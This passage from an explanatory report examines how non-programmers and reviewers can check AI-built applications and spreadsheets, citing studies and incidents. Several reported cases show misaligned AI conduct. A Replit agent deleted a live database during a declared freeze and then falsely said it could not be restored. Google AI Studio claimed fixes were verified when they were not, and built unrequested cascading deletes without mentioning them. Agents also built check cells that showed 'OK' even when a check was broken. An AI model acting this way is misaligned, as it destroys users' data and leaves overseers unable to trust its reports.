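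The stronger model did no better than the baseline. But Deng and colleagues tested nothing newer than GPT-5.6, and earlier models probably wrote the 200 applications. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, which may do better.

The baseline figure does not show that newer models have eliminated three-quarters of such faults, because the researchers chose faults that had already happened once, and even the original agent would probably not have repeated all of them. Chance plays a large part in whether a fault recurs. In 22 percent of the combinations of fault and set-up, three identical runs did not all have the same outcome.

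Even a low rate for each fault adds up over a whole application, as cell errors do in a spreadsheet. If an agent rebuilds an application that had six vulnerabilities, with an independent 25.7 percent chance of repeating each one, the probability that at least one comes back is 83 percent. At 11 percent per fault, the probability is 50 percent.

In 90 of the 434 runs in which the fault came back, the agent had noted the risk in its log. Often it had written a warning or a comment in the code instead of a fix. The officer never opens the code and so won't see such a comment, though a developer might find it later.

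### The Lovable database flaw

A weakness in how a platform builds applications can put many of them at risk at once. This happened with Lovable in 2025. In *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, Palmer (2025) describes how he and a colleague found the flaw, which is listed under that number in a public catalog of security flaws. Both worked at Replit, a competitor of Lovable, but an engineer at another company, Palantir, found the flaw independently.

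In many web applications, the browser sends requests to a program on a server, which then queries the database. Applications built with Lovable let the browser query a database from the company Supabase directly, using a key that anyone could copy from the page. This is safe if the database has proper *row-level security*, rules for who may read or change each row. Many Lovable applications had no such rules, or had rules that did not work.

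If the expense tool were built this way, Ana's browser would request her claims from the database. Without row-level security, Ana or a stranger who had never logged in could edit that request to retrieve everyone's claims.

Palmer and his colleague checked 1,645 projects from Lovable's showcase with a script that tried to get every row from each table the homepage used. It succeeded in 170 projects, about 10 percent. The exposed data included names, phone numbers and payment details, but Palmer does not say how many of the tables held private data. Some may have been safe to expose, as a public price list would be. The script also checked only homepages and never logged in, so it could have missed many other faults. This may partly explain why the figure is so much lower than Deng's 91 percent, which came from auditing all the code for every type of fault.

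Lovable released a security scan in April 2025. According to Palmer, it checked whether an application had any row-level security rules, but not whether they were correct. In May, he and his colleague returned to a site that a Lovable employee maintained. They added a record and marked it as paid without paying. An author who could not read the rules would have had little reason to doubt a scan that found nothing wrong.

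INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), the entry published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. Lovable disputes that the flaw is its own. NVD's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025), the entry in the American government's vulnerability database, records the company's position that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data. On that view, the finance officer would be responsible for database rules that the officer never asked for, could not read and probably did not know existed.

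### Two incidents

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, became popular in January 2026. Its founder said publicly that he had not written any of its code. Wiz, a company that sells protection against security flaws, examined the site and published its findings in *Hacking Moltbook*. Within minutes, the company's researchers found the key to a Supabase database that lacked row-level security. They could read and change everything in it, including 35,000 e-mail addresses, private messages and the login tokens for 1.5 million agents' accounts.

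Moltbook's team responded quickly but needed several attempts to fix the problem, the last of which came just under three hours after the first report. Researchers at Wiz helped throughout and found the remaining holes after each round. After the first two fixes, they could still rewrite other people's posts. After the third, they found another table, with more than 29,000 e-mail addresses.

When a coding agent runs commands as well as proposing them, its mistakes can also directly affect the systems it is connected to, as Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026) point out in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's agent when it deleted the live database, even though he had declared a freeze on all changes. According to Fortune (2025), the database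 held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

SaaStr says the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters not to make changes. The larger problem was that the development and live versions of the application used the same database, so the agent had access to the real data while it worked. SaaStr accepts some of the blame because its team had never considered that the two versions might share a database. TechTarget reports that the agent afterwards falsely claimed that nobody could restore the database to an earlier version.

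Reading the application's code might not have prevented this. A professional developer would probably have asked where the live data was before letting an agent work on the project. Lemkin had written instructions, but an agent can act against instructions. Keeping the live data in a separate database that the agent couldn't access would have protected it.

Replit's documentation now says that each published application gets its own live database. This partly protects authors who would not have thought to ask for one. But when they publish a new version, changes to the structure of the development database, including deleted tables, also apply to the live one.

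### Spreadsheets built by AI

AI can also build spreadsheets, which an author who knows formulas can check. In *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets*, Thorne (2025) gave about 20 models a version of Panko's wall bid, which has become a standard test, and 16 worked out the right bid.

A spreadsheet can give the right answer and still not work properly, as Grossman, Chen and Datuashvili (2026) found with the original task in *Spreadsheet Modeling Experiments Using GPTs on Small Problem Statements*. They used Excel AI, an add-on to ChatGPT, with GPT-4o, which is now an old model. They told it to use formulas, but it entered the correct bids as plain numbers, so the bids would not have updated if the client had wanted a longer wall. The tool then offered to make the sheet "dynamic", and the result was close to perfect. In a second attempt with a slightly different request, the same offer led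 to a damaged file in which some formulas were right, some wrong and some missing.

A simpler task produced a more deceptive error. Grossman and colleagues asked for a spreadsheet that adds up what a man spends on apples in a month. The tool made up plausible prices and quantities and calculated each day's cost correctly, but then multiplied that cost by the number of apples again. The spreadsheet gave the total as about $1,352 instead of about $160. Grossman and colleagues concluded that such tools were not suitable for novices, because the user has to be able to check the formulas.

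Newer models do much better on small tasks, so researchers have moved to harder ones. *MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 agents in October 2026, some running GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Each agent had to build 101 financial spreadsheets from scratch, the longest of which would take an experienced person an estimated 33 hours. OpenAI and Anthropic helped fund the work.

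The best agent passed only 16 percent of the tasks, but to pass, a spreadsheet also had to meet most of a long list of standards for layout, documentation and ease of changing. Judged on accuracy alone, the top agents got most of the easy tasks right. The most accurate agent got every answer right in 59 percent of the remaining tasks and 45 percent of the hardest group. A single wrong answer was enough to fail a task, and one task had 130 questions. There was no human comparison group, so we don't know how many of these spreadsheets a professional would have got right.

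The strongest agents rarely made mistakes in construction. Among the attempts by Claude and GPT agents that contained a wrong answer, 85 percent failed because the agent had misread the instructions or lacked professional judgment. One agent, for example, paid staff their full monthly salary twice a month. Aurigemma and Panko had found a similar pattern in students' spreadsheets, although the two studies sort errors differently. Someone who knows the business is most likely to catch mistakes of this kind, if they can follow the formulas. But Poeltl and colleagues found that on harder tasks the agents often wrote long, nested formulas that were very difficult to review.

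The agents also built checks into their spreadsheets, with a single cell to show whether all of them had passed. In dozens of workbooks, this cell could show "OK" even when a check was broken. In one workbook, the formula counted only checks that showed "FAIL", so it missed broken checks, which showed an error code instead.

An author who cannot follow a spreadsheet might ask an AI to explain it. In *GDP.xlsx*, Garre, Mehta and Chen (2026) tested how well models answer professionals' questions about existing workbooks. All three work for Surge AI, which sells training data to AI developers. The best model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, gave a fully correct answer in 38 percent of attempts. The test is harder than everyday use, since the professionals built their questions around work in which AI had already failed them. Many of the questions ask for a complete list, and a reader can easily mistake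 an incomplete list for a full one. In one case, a model left out three tenancies that qualified only because of break clauses, which were on a separate tab.

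## What an author can check without reading the code

An author who cannot read code can still try the tool, compare its results with cases worked by hand, test it against written requirements, read the AI's explanation of the code, or ask the AI whether the code is right. Most people who vibe code know they should check somehow. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 of them, split equally among non-developers, novices and professionals. All three groups largely agreed that AI-written code is useful but often flawed, and sometimes wrong in ways that don't show.

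Non-developers were the group most likely to give up on an error because they could not understand the code, and the only group in which anyone reported never checking code before using it. About 45 percent of professionals said they always checked. These are self-reports, and people probably overstate how careful they are.

Coding practice seems to matter more than job title. When Fawzy and colleagues controlled for AI tool use and weekly hours of coding without AI, job title no longer predicted how often people checked. Hours of coding without AI still did, and nearly half of the non-developers had none.

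### Trying the tool

The most common check is to run the program and see whether it works. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) sorts scientists' accounts of how they checked AI-written code. In 53 percent of the accounts, the scientist ran the code. In 7.5 percent, the scientist compared the output with a known result, and in under 3 percent, the scientist used a set of tests. Many of these people could read code, and 19 percent said they had read what the AI wrote.

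Trying a tool shows whether it does the job at all. The finance officer will notice a missing button, a page that crashes or a receipt photo that doesn't load. But this covers only the cases the officer happens to try. Suppose a fault affects a share p of all claims, and the officer enters n ordinary claims chosen without any plan. The probability that none of them triggers the fault is

(1 − p)^n

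If the fault affects one claim in a hundred, an officer who enters 20 claims has an 82 percent chance of missing it, and would have to enter 299 to have a 95 percent chance of finding it. An officer who suspects that the tool mishandles claims dated on the last day of the month can find out by entering one claim with that date. No number of honest claims would reveal that Ana can open Ben's claim, because filing an honest claim never involves trying to open someone else's.

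*How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (O'Brien, 2025) reports on interviews with 14 scientists and on some of their conversations with AI. Eleven of them checked code by running it and inspecting the output, and most were confident that they could catch errors. The conversations showed three cases in which the scientist had apparently missed something.

One scientist asked ChatGPT to add a feature to a program of about 250 lines that collected data from a camera. ChatGPT returned a new version without the lines that turned the cameras on, and the scientist discovered the next day that they had recorded nothing overnight. Another asked for a program to process a signal. It ran, but it smoothed the data over twice the intended length of time and failed to merge duplicate events. The missing recordings were bound to be noticed, but the wrongly processed signal still looked like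 a result, and the scientist noticed nothing unusual until O'Brien asked about it.

### Comparing results with cases worked by hand

To catch a wrong result that looks right, the officer needs to know the right answer from somewhere other than the tool. The officer could enter a few test claims and work out the March total with a calculator. These could include one claim dated 31 March and another dated 1 April, two identical taxi fares, a claim that finance has rejected, and an amount typed with a comma instead of a decimal point. If the tool shows a different total, either the tool or the officer's calculation is wrong. *Vibe coding for clinicians* (Ong, Livingstone and colleagues, 2026) similarly suggests that doctors who build their own software try simple edge cases, meaning inputs at the limits of what the tool should handle, because these can expose hidden assumptions.

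Such a comparison can reveal wrong arithmetic, claims that the tool drops or counts twice, and some misread instructions. It would have caught the error in the apple spreadsheet, which multiplied by the number of apples twice. It does not catch a mistake the author makes in both places, such as forgetting the second worker in the wall bid.

Old records are a better source of answers because they were settled before the tool existed. The officer could enter last March's claims, which finance has already paid, and compare the total with the bank statement. The officer could also check the tool on new claims by running it alongside the old e-mail process for a month. Neither check would show who else can read the claims.

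### Testing against written requirements

A list of requirements lets the author test the software systematically, rather than just use it, by going through the list line by line and trying to break each rule. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (Mancas and Mancas, 2026) describes the best-documented case of someone without programming training doing this. Cristina Mancas, a primary school teacher in Bucharest, wanted an application for managing school trips. She wrote most of the specification herself, in Romanian, and her co-author, the computer scientist Christian Mancas, added four technical requirements.

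The detailed specification required, for example, that a class have between 10 and 27 pupils, that pupils be born after 2013 and be at least six when they enroll, and that only pupils in a class be able to join its trips. Google AI Studio built the application in about seven minutes. For comparison, Christian Mancas built his own version in Microsoft Access, a database program, in about four hours. Testing the AI's version took the two of them more than 24 hours.

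Much of the application worked, including most of the rules. But it enforced the rule about birth dates only if the user picked the date from a calendar. A user who typed the date could enter anything, even a future date, and the application stored it. Two financial tables had their headings shifted by one column, so each heading was above the wrong numbers. The testers also moved a trip to the year 1. No written requirement ruled that out, but they recognized it as absurd.

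The follow-up paper, *Recursively Testing and Vibe Debugging a Google AI Studio Generated Vibe-Coded Database* (Mancas and Mancas, 2026), covers the repairs. The testers sent the AI three lists of faults and requests and tested its work after each. They worked for more than 56 hours in total, with the teacher doing about 80 percent of the work, while the AI worked for a little over three hours. The testers used more than 20 of their hours to test the whole application a final time, in case the repairs had broken anything else, and found no new faults.

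Mancas and Mancas's evidence supports the claim that a patient non-developer can find and remove many visible faults, which is narrower than their conclusion that even non-developers can obtain a "bug-free" application this way. The worst hidden fault was discovered because the engineer tried to run a database script that the application had exported. In the script, the AI had linked the tables so that deleting a record would also delete everything that depended on it. Deleting one county would also delete its towns, schools, classes and trips, along with the pupils' enrollments. Nobody had asked for this, and the AI had not mentioned it.

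The teacher could have found this by deleting a county and then looking for its schools, but only if she had thought to try it. The repair is also hard to judge without reading the code. The AI reported removing the instruction from the exported script, but that alone would not change what happens when someone deletes a county in the application.

Tests based on a specification also miss any requirement that nobody wrote down. The specification described a single-user program and had no rule about who may see the children's names and birth dates, so testing against it would not show whether a stranger could see them.

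### Who is good at it

People differ in how skilled they are at writing requirements and noticing where a program departs from them. In *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026) tested 100 students in Zurich. Each student explored small sample applications, then had an AI reproduce or extend them through written requests alone. The students could see the resulting application but never its code. A grader scored how well each feature worked.

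Students who scored higher on a computer science test tended to do better at vibe coding, with a correlation of 0.39 (0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Students who wrote better short essays also tended to do better, with a correlation of 0.29. Together, the two scores accounted for about 21 percent of the variation in vibe coding performance. After the researchers adjusted for general reasoning ability, the correlation with computer science was 0.28, while the one with writing fell to 0.19 and was no longer statistically significant.

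Students who knew more computer science did better, even though they could not see any code. Thorgeirsson and colleagues suggest that studying it may teach people to break a problem into parts, or give them the vocabulary for a precise request, but the correlation does not show whether either explanation is right. Using chatbots a lot was apparently no substitute for this knowledge, since the students who used them most did slightly worse.

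All 100 students had taken an introductory computer science course, so the finance officer would not have qualified for the study. The grades also measured only what the applications visibly did, so a student could have earned full marks for an application with a serious security fault.

In the study's trial run, some of the ten students overlooked features of the sample applications, even though the task included exploring them. The researchers then added a display of how many features a student had tried, and in the main study students tried every feature before 297 of 300 submissions. The officer could get much the same effect from a checklist.

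### Reading the AI's explanation

The AI can describe its code in ordinary language. This seems the closest substitute for reading the code, and business users are well placed to benefit because they know the business. Virk and Liu (2025) tested how well such descriptions work in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*.

In one study, ten people each reviewed eight analyses of 27 weeks of sales and marketing data from a hypothetical television company. They worked in marketing, sales or business development, used marketing data at least monthly and had no professional experience of programming or data science. An AI model, Llama 3.1 70B, had written and run the code for each analysis, then explained the methods and results in plain language. The participants saw only these explanations and had to list anything wrong or missing.

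The experiment strongly encouraged participants to be critical. A highlighted note with each analysis warned that the AI often made mistakes, some of which might be hard to notice. Participants first had to restate the AI's method in their own words, which made it hard to skim. The three who did best would earn a $6 bonus on top of their $8 pay. Overconfidence, which explains a lot about spreadsheet errors, should therefore have mattered less here than usual.

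Even so, the participants did not reliably catch any of the flaws. Only one person noticed many of the flaws, and everyone missed some that could have led to a bad business decision. Technical difficulty was only part of the reason. When the AI explained sudden peaks in sales without considering holidays, most of these marketing and sales professionals did not object. When it looked for the best way to increase sales, it considered only spending levels the company had already tried, and nobody questioned that.

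Participants were better at spotting something wrong than something missing. In one task the AI was supposed to add new factors that might help predict sales, and no one named a factor it had missed. Omissions are as hard to see in an explanation as in a spreadsheet. Some participants also raised mistaken objections, and an author who acts on one could make a sound program worse.

Virk and Liu suspected that readers were missing the AI's decisions in paragraphs of text, or could not imagine what else the AI might have done. They recruited 18 more people and produced new explanations divided into clear steps. For half of the tasks, each person also saw two alternatives to every step, such as a different measure of accuracy.

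In the clearest result, the AI was supposed to find how much sales would rise at the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tried only $1,000. An author can spot this flaw without knowing statistics.

| What participants read | Noticed the pricing flaw |
|---|---|
| Ordinary paragraphs (first experiment) | 5 of 10 |
| Clear steps | 8 of 9 |
| Clear steps with alternatives | 4 of 9 |

Clear steps probably helped, and the technical detail in the alternatives may have hidden the flaw again. But with only nine people in each group, a gap as wide as eight versus four would turn up about 13 percent of the time even if the alternatives made no difference. And in four of the eight tasks, the people who saw alternatives found the most flaws, although those flaws had little to do with the alternatives. Virk and Liu think that having options to compare may have made people think harder.

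An author at work would face a harder task in one important respect. Virk and Liu had checked every explanation against the code and corrected any errors, so participants could trust that the AI had done what the explanation described. They also left out faults that exist only in the code. The finance officer gets the AI's own uncorrected explanation and has to catch both the flaws it describes and the ones it leaves out. If an explanation included nine in ten flaws and the officer noticed half of those, the officer would catch 45 percent of the flaws.

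Checking would be easier in some ways outside the experiments, because people can ask follow-up questions and may be more alert when the data comes from their own company. Llama 3.1 is also an old model, and a current one would make fewer mistakes in analyses like these. But the experiments measured how well readers notice mistakes, and a better model does not make people better at noticing the remaining ones.

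A true explanation can also describe a fault without seeming to. Suppose the officer asks how the expense tool displays a claim, and the AI answers that the server confirms that the user has logged in, looks up the claim with the number in the web address and sends it to the user's browser. The answer is accurate, and it contains no step in which the server checks whose claim it is. That missing check is the fault that lets Ana read Ben's claim. A developer would probably notice the gap at once, but to the officer the answer would sound like a description of a tool that works.

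An AI's explanations of code are persuasive even to people with some programming experience. Four of the scientists O'Brien interviewed used them to check code, and one accepted an unfamiliar function because ChatGPT "gave a good paragraph about it". O'Brien calls this circular, since the explanation is as unverified as the code until someone compares it with an outside source.

### Asking the AI whether the code is right

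The quickest check is to ask the AI whether it has made any mistakes, but its answer can be unreliable. After each of three lists of faults in the school-trips application, Google AI Studio replied that it had completed and verified everything on the list. The first time, testers found that the backup files wouldn't open in Access, most of the promised subtotals were missing and a user could still type in an impossible birth date. The second time, it had fixed the birth dates but not several other things. The third time, everything on the list passed except one small feature that the testers decided they could do without. The testers therefore couldn't tell from the AI's replies which repairs had worked.

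General requests to be careful don't seem to help much either. In the experiment by Deng and colleagues, asking the agent to review its own changes made almost no difference. Models also tend to agree with the person asking, as official guidance now warns, so an officer who asks "This is secure, isn't it?" makes a yes more likely.

It would be more useful for the officer to ask for something they can test, such as step-by-step instructions for opening a colleague's claim. The officer could then follow the instructions using two test accounts. If they work, the fault is real, regardless of the AI's assessment. If they fail, the officer has learned only that this attempt failed. It may also help to ask which known risks the AI has left in place, because agents in the same experiment sometimes noted a risk in their logs without fixing it.

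Tests that the AI writes for its own code give an author little assurance. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) argues that tests are no longer independent evidence when the same AI writes both them and the code. For example, an AI that wrongly assumes rejected claims count toward the total can put that mistake in both the program and its tests, which would then pass.

*Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) says that AI-written tests may be incomplete and recommends that people plan the tests and compare them with the requirements. A larger number of tests is weak evidence that they are complete. In *Can AI Guide Testing Without Generating Tests?* (2026), 18 novice programmers wrote tests with either a general-purpose AI or a tutor that gave advice but no code. The general-purpose AI group wrote more tests, but the two groups were about equally likely to cover all the requirements.

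Some newer systems assign building and testing to different AI agents. *AppLooper* (2026) describes one for people who have an idea for an application but little programming experience. Some of its agents build the application, and others test it by acting as users. This could catch faults that a single agent overlooks while building. But all the agents run on the same underlying model, so the testing agents have the same gaps in knowledge as the building agents. A separate AI reviewer that had no part in writing the code is a different kind of check.

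### Tools that show the steps

Researchers have also designed software to help people double-check AI output. *Co-audit* (2023) calls these programs "co-audit" tools. ColDeco, an experimental add-in for Excel, is one of the few meant for people who don't read code. *COLDECO* (Ferdowsi, Williams and colleagues, 2023) explains it with the example of an analyst who asks an AI for a column of people's initials.

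The first few rows look right. But the AI's code takes the first letter of the first, middle and last names and joins them, and it fails for anyone without a middle name. ColDeco makes this visible in two ways:

- *Summary rows* sort the table into groups of rows that the code treats alike and show one example from each. Here there are two groups, and in the example from the smaller one, the initials are missing.
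- *Helper columns* break the calculation into steps and show the result of each step in the table. The analyst can see that the code found the first and last letters and failed at the middle one.

Both features show the analyst concrete values to judge instead of code. The summary rows also help with rare cases, because the analyst sees an example of a case that affects two rows in 5,000 as easily as one that affects half the rows.

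In one test, 24 spreadsheet users each had up to seven minutes to decide whether each of four AI-written programs was correct. Participants recognized the two correct programs in 43 of 48 attempts. The other two programs gave wrong results on a small number of rows, and participants judged them correctly in only 20 of 48 attempts, misjudged them in 12 and ran out of time in 16. The faulty programs were also more complicated, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from the difficulty of finding faults and how much from the difficulty of the task.

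For each program, only half of the participants had the helper columns, which did not measurably improve their answers. For one of the faulty programs, two of the 12 people with helper columns got it right, compared with seven of the 12 without, though the difference may be due to chance. Ferdowsi and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to the time limit and the number of steps that people had to unfold. Participants rated the feature highly. Eighteen of the 24 were at least moderately experienced programmers, so people who can't program might do worse.

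Another approach is to let the user follow along while the AI builds. *TableTalk* (Liang, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that builds a spreadsheet in small pieces and offers three possible next steps each time. Twenty people tried it, and other spreadsheet users were 2.3 times as likely to prefer the results to those of an ordinary agent. People can prefer a spreadsheet that contains an error, but a user who watches each piece appear has a chance to question it.

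These tools suit calculations, where every step produces a value a person can look at. ColDeco could help the officer check how an expense total is calculated, but it has nothing to display for a missing permission check.

### Ten properties of the expense tool

How much the officer can check therefore depends on what the tool is supposed to do. The table lists ten properties the expense tool should have and, for each, the simplest check likely to expose a failure.

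| Property | What would expose a failure |
|---|---|
| A colleague can file a claim with a receipt photo | Normal use |
| Finance can see the claim and mark it as paid | Normal use |
| The login refuses a wrong password | Planned test |
| The monthly total counts each claim once, in the right month | Planned test |
| The tool refuses negative amounts and future dates, however the user enters them | Planned test |
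| Ben cannot open Ana's claim by pasting its web address | Planned test |
| A backup restores every claim and receipt | Planned test |
| The server checks permission for every kind of request, including those with no button on the page | Expert or automated inspection |
| The code that browsers download contains no passwords or secret keys | Expert or automated inspection |
| Text that someone types into a claim cannot run as code in another person's browser | Expert or automated inspection |

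Normal use reveals the first two because somebody will complain. For example, a colleague who can't attach a receipt will write to the officer within minutes.

Nobody complains about the next five problems until it is too late. People who enter the correct password would never notice that a login doesn't check it, like the one Deng and colleagues found. A backup that doesn't work looks like any other file until someone needs it. The officer can test for all five problems without technical knowledge, but has to decide to do it and know what a failure would look like. To test the pasted address, the officer makes two test accounts, copies the address of a claim from one and opens it while logged in to the other.

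If Ben gets an error message, the test has shown only that the tool refused one kind of request from one kind of user. The expense tool has at least six kinds of request, since people can view, edit or delete a claim, open a receipt, mark a claim as paid and export the month's claims. Each can come from a stranger, a colleague or someone in finance, which makes at least 18 combinations, and most of them have no address that the officer could paste. In some applications every page has the same address, so the test shows nothing.

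The remaining three properties concern things that never appear on the screen. With instructions from the internet, the officer might test a few cases, such as typing a harmless piece of code into a claim to see whether it runs. But attackers can write such code in many ways, and the officer cannot tell which ones matter. *Vibe Coding in Practice* reports that early vibe-coded products that looked finished repeatedly failed basic security scans because of faults such as passwords in the code and missing login checks.

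The results of the planned tests also go out of date. If the officer asks the agent for a larger button next month, the agent may also change the code behind the monthly total, and the officer would find out only by repeating the tests. The teacher in Bucharest and her co-author did repeat all of theirs, which took more than 20 hours, but an officer with other work to do is more likely to check only the button.

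Ong and colleagues accept the author's own testing as the main safeguard only for personal tools that involve no patient data and do not affect clinical decisions. They want a second person to review the logic of an administrative tool that a team shares. The expense tool has 40 users and holds their bank details.

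## What expert and automated reviewers can catch

Suppose the finance officer asks a developer in the IT department to review the expense tool before colleagues start using it. The developer can read the code and knows that the server should check whose claim it is sending. How much the review helps depends on the developer's *detection rate*, the share of errors that a reviewer finds. Researchers usually measure it by planting errors in a spreadsheet or program and counting how many the reviewers report.

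### One reviewer or several

In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) had 60 students look for eight planted errors in a spreadsheet. The students first inspected it alone, then met in 20 groups of three and inspected it again. Students working alone found 63 percent of the errors, and the groups found 83 percent.

Independent reviewers would have done better still. The calculation works the same way as the one for errors in spreadsheet cells. If each of k reviewers finds a share d of the errors, and their misses are independent, the share that at least one of them finds is

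D = 1 − (1 − d)^k

If three reviewers each catch 63 percent of errors independently, together they should catch 95 percent. Panko's groups missed 17 percent, more than three times the predicted 5 percent.

The meetings did little harm. The groups pooled the errors their members had found alone but found no new ones, and only one group lost an error in the process. The shortfall arose mostly because members of the same group had missed the same errors.

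This happens when some errors are harder to find than others. Suppose 95 percent of students find each of four easy errors, and 31 percent find each of the other four, which are hard. The average is still 63 percent. Three reviewers would find nearly all the easy errors but only 67 percent of the hard ones, or 84 percent overall, which is close to the result for Panko's groups. Reviewers can also miss the same errors because they have had the same training or heard the same wrong description of what the program does.

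Errors in program code seem to be harder to find. According to Panko's review of the research, a single inspector finds only 20 to 40 percent of the errors in a piece of code. Most of those studies are from the 1970s to the 1990s, and languages and tools have changed since. The table shows what the formula predicts for several reviewers.

| One reviewer finds | Three independent reviewers find | Five independent reviewers find |
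|---|---|---|
| 20% | 49% | 67% |
| 40% | 78% | 92% |
| 63% | 95% | 99% |

Real inspection teams usually have three to eight members and find 60 to 80 percent.

Reviewers can miss errors even when they can see how something works. Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues (1996), in *Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection*, gave 113 MBA students a one-page spreadsheet with eight planted errors. The students found about half, and those who could see the formulas did no better than those who saw only the numbers. Panko describes an experiment in which experienced spreadsheet developers also missed many of the 14 planted errors. Half of the errors were each found by fewer than 40 percent of the developers, and nobody found all 14.

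A developer who knows what to look for in the expense tool may do better than these averages, but developers do not always think about security. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) asked roughly 180 developers which issues they focus on during code review, and only nine mentioned security. Once the researchers brought it up, 111 said they always considered it.

### Developers who could check more carefully

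People who can read AI-written code often do not read all of it. For *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 116 people in Bangladesh who use AI coding tools, most of them software engineers. Only 25 percent said they read every line before running the code. Another 45 percent read it but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30 percent skimmed it or ran it straight away. About one in five used peer review to check the code.

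All but one of the 116 respondents had at some point accepted AI-written code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. Most experienced developers have probably accepted buggy code from a human colleague at least once too, which makes this figure less damning. More usefully, respondents who read more carefully reported accepting buggy code less often, with a correlation of −0.53.

This does not prove that careful reading prevented the bugs. Respondents rated both their own care and their own mistakes, and conscientious people may have other habits that prevent bugs. But people who barely read the code may never discover some of the bugs they accept, which would make the true relationship stronger than the survey suggests.

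The share of respondents who read every line jumped from roughly one in ten among those with up to seven years of programming experience to about half among those with eight years or more. Latif and colleagues also collected some of the reasons for accepting code too easily. One developer approved a change after a quick look because the AI's summary sounded so confident, saying, "The confident tone did the reviewing for me." Another kept code he had doubts about because he had already paid for the AI to write it.

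If the officer sends the expense tool to a busy developer who replies "looks fine", the officer cannot tell whether the developer read all of the code or only tried the login page.

### Scanners, tests and AI reviewers

A *scanner* can do part of the checking by comparing code with a fixed set of rules, usually without running it. Scanners are cheap, give the same result every time and are good at catching faults that look alike in every program, such as a password written into the code. But a general-purpose scanner has no rule about who owns an expense claim, so it cannot check whether Ana's employer allows her to open claim 1042. Spreadsheet scanners have similar limits. In one experiment Panko describes, they found only 27 percent of the planted errors.

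Tests can check the employer's own rules, such as who may open whose claim, but only in the cases that someone thinks to test.

An *AI reviewer* is a language model that reads code and comments on likely faults. It can look for problems that nobody has written a rule or a test for, and can often infer from the names in the code that a claim should belong to someone. But its comments may be wrong and can differ from one run to the next.

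### From 11,150 reports to 1,186 faults

Deng and colleagues' audit of 200 vibe-coded applications shows how much sorting such comments can need. They gave two coding agents, which ran on different models, two sets of security instructions each, producing four separate AI audits of every application.

| Stage | Reports remaining |
|---|---|
| Raw reports from the four audits | 11,150 |
| After merging duplicates and removing faults that AI had not introduced | 2,125 |
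| After an AI validator investigated each one | 1,287 |
| After two researchers reviewed each one | 1,186 |

The first drop is the largest, but it is a poor measure of false alarms because the audits often described the same fault in different words. The later drops are a better measure. Of the 2,125 distinct candidates, 939 (44 percent) did not hold up. The validator, another AI agent, traced whether an attacker's input could reach the suspected fault and then tried a harmless attack on the live site. It removed 838 candidates. The two researchers removed the other 101, about 8 percent of those the validator had passed.

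Each application had an average of 56 raw reports, of which about 11 remained as candidates and six were real faults. An officer who received the 11 candidates could not tell which six were real. The officer could ask the coding agent to fix all 11, but it might then change code that already worked.

These counts do not measure how many faults the audits missed, because the 11,150 include only what the audits reported. The validator may also have rejected some real faults, which the researchers would not have noticed because they reviewed only the candidates it passed.

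Deng and colleagues therefore looked for missed faults in two other ways. First, two outside security researchers examined 20 applications without seeing the AI's reports and found nothing the audits had missed. With only 20 applications, the true share with a missed fault could still be as high as about 15 percent. The comparison also can't reveal faults that both the researchers and the AI overlooked.

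The second check used Juice Shop, a practice application with deliberate, publicly listed security faults. The audits found 95.7 percent of them. Many of these faults were probably in the models' training data, though some became public only after training.

### How many bugs AI reviewers find

Researchers can measure how many faults reviewers miss by using bugs that people have already found and fixed. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 changes to open-source programs that had each introduced a known bug. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the changes were final, and the rest were discovered later. The AI reviewers examined each change without being told that it contained a bug.

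The best reviewer, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its first five comments 71.9 percent of the time. Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, did so 47.7 percent of the time. Newer models have come out since, so the best rate may already be higher. An Opus 5 review cost $2.97 on average and took about ten minutes.

Opus 5 found 79.6 percent of the bugs that human reviewers had caught, but only 64.2 percent of the ones they had missed, so human and AI reviewers miss some of the same bugs. Together they found 82.1 percent of the bugs, whereas independent reviewers with the same detection rates would have found 86 percent. Yang and colleagues chose the bugs so that human reviewers had caught half of them, so the 50 percent human detection rate doesn't show how good human reviewers are.

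*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower figure, with the best reviewers finding only about a third of the known bugs. But it tested older models, and all of its bugs had come to light after the original review. GPT-5 mini, a small model tested in both studies, found about a third of such bugs in each. The results therefore differ less than the headline figures suggest.

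Pereira and colleagues also tested a commercial product, Google's Gemini Code Assist. They rated 78 percent of its comments as useful, but it found only 8.1 percent of the known bugs. An author who received mostly useful comments from it could not tell how many bugs it had missed.

The expense tool would be harder to review than most of the changes in these tests. AI reviewers found fewer bugs in larger changes. The typical change in Yang's collection was 189 lines long, while the first version of a vibe-coded application can be thousands of lines long. AI reviewers' performance also fell by up to 25.5 percent on a large company's private code. This was partly because fewer of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines alone, so a reviewer had to know more about the project.

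AI reviewers opened the file with the bug in 95.6 percent of reviews but identified the bug in only 56.2 percent, so they rarely failed because they had looked in the wrong place. In one case, every model accepted a faulty condition because a code comment and the description of the change both said it worked as intended. Misleading comments are a particular risk with vibe-coded tools, because an AI usually writes the comments as well as the code.

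Yang and colleagues did not measure false alarms. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that models tend to criticize correct code and that more detailed instructions can make this worse.

### When a model reviews its own code

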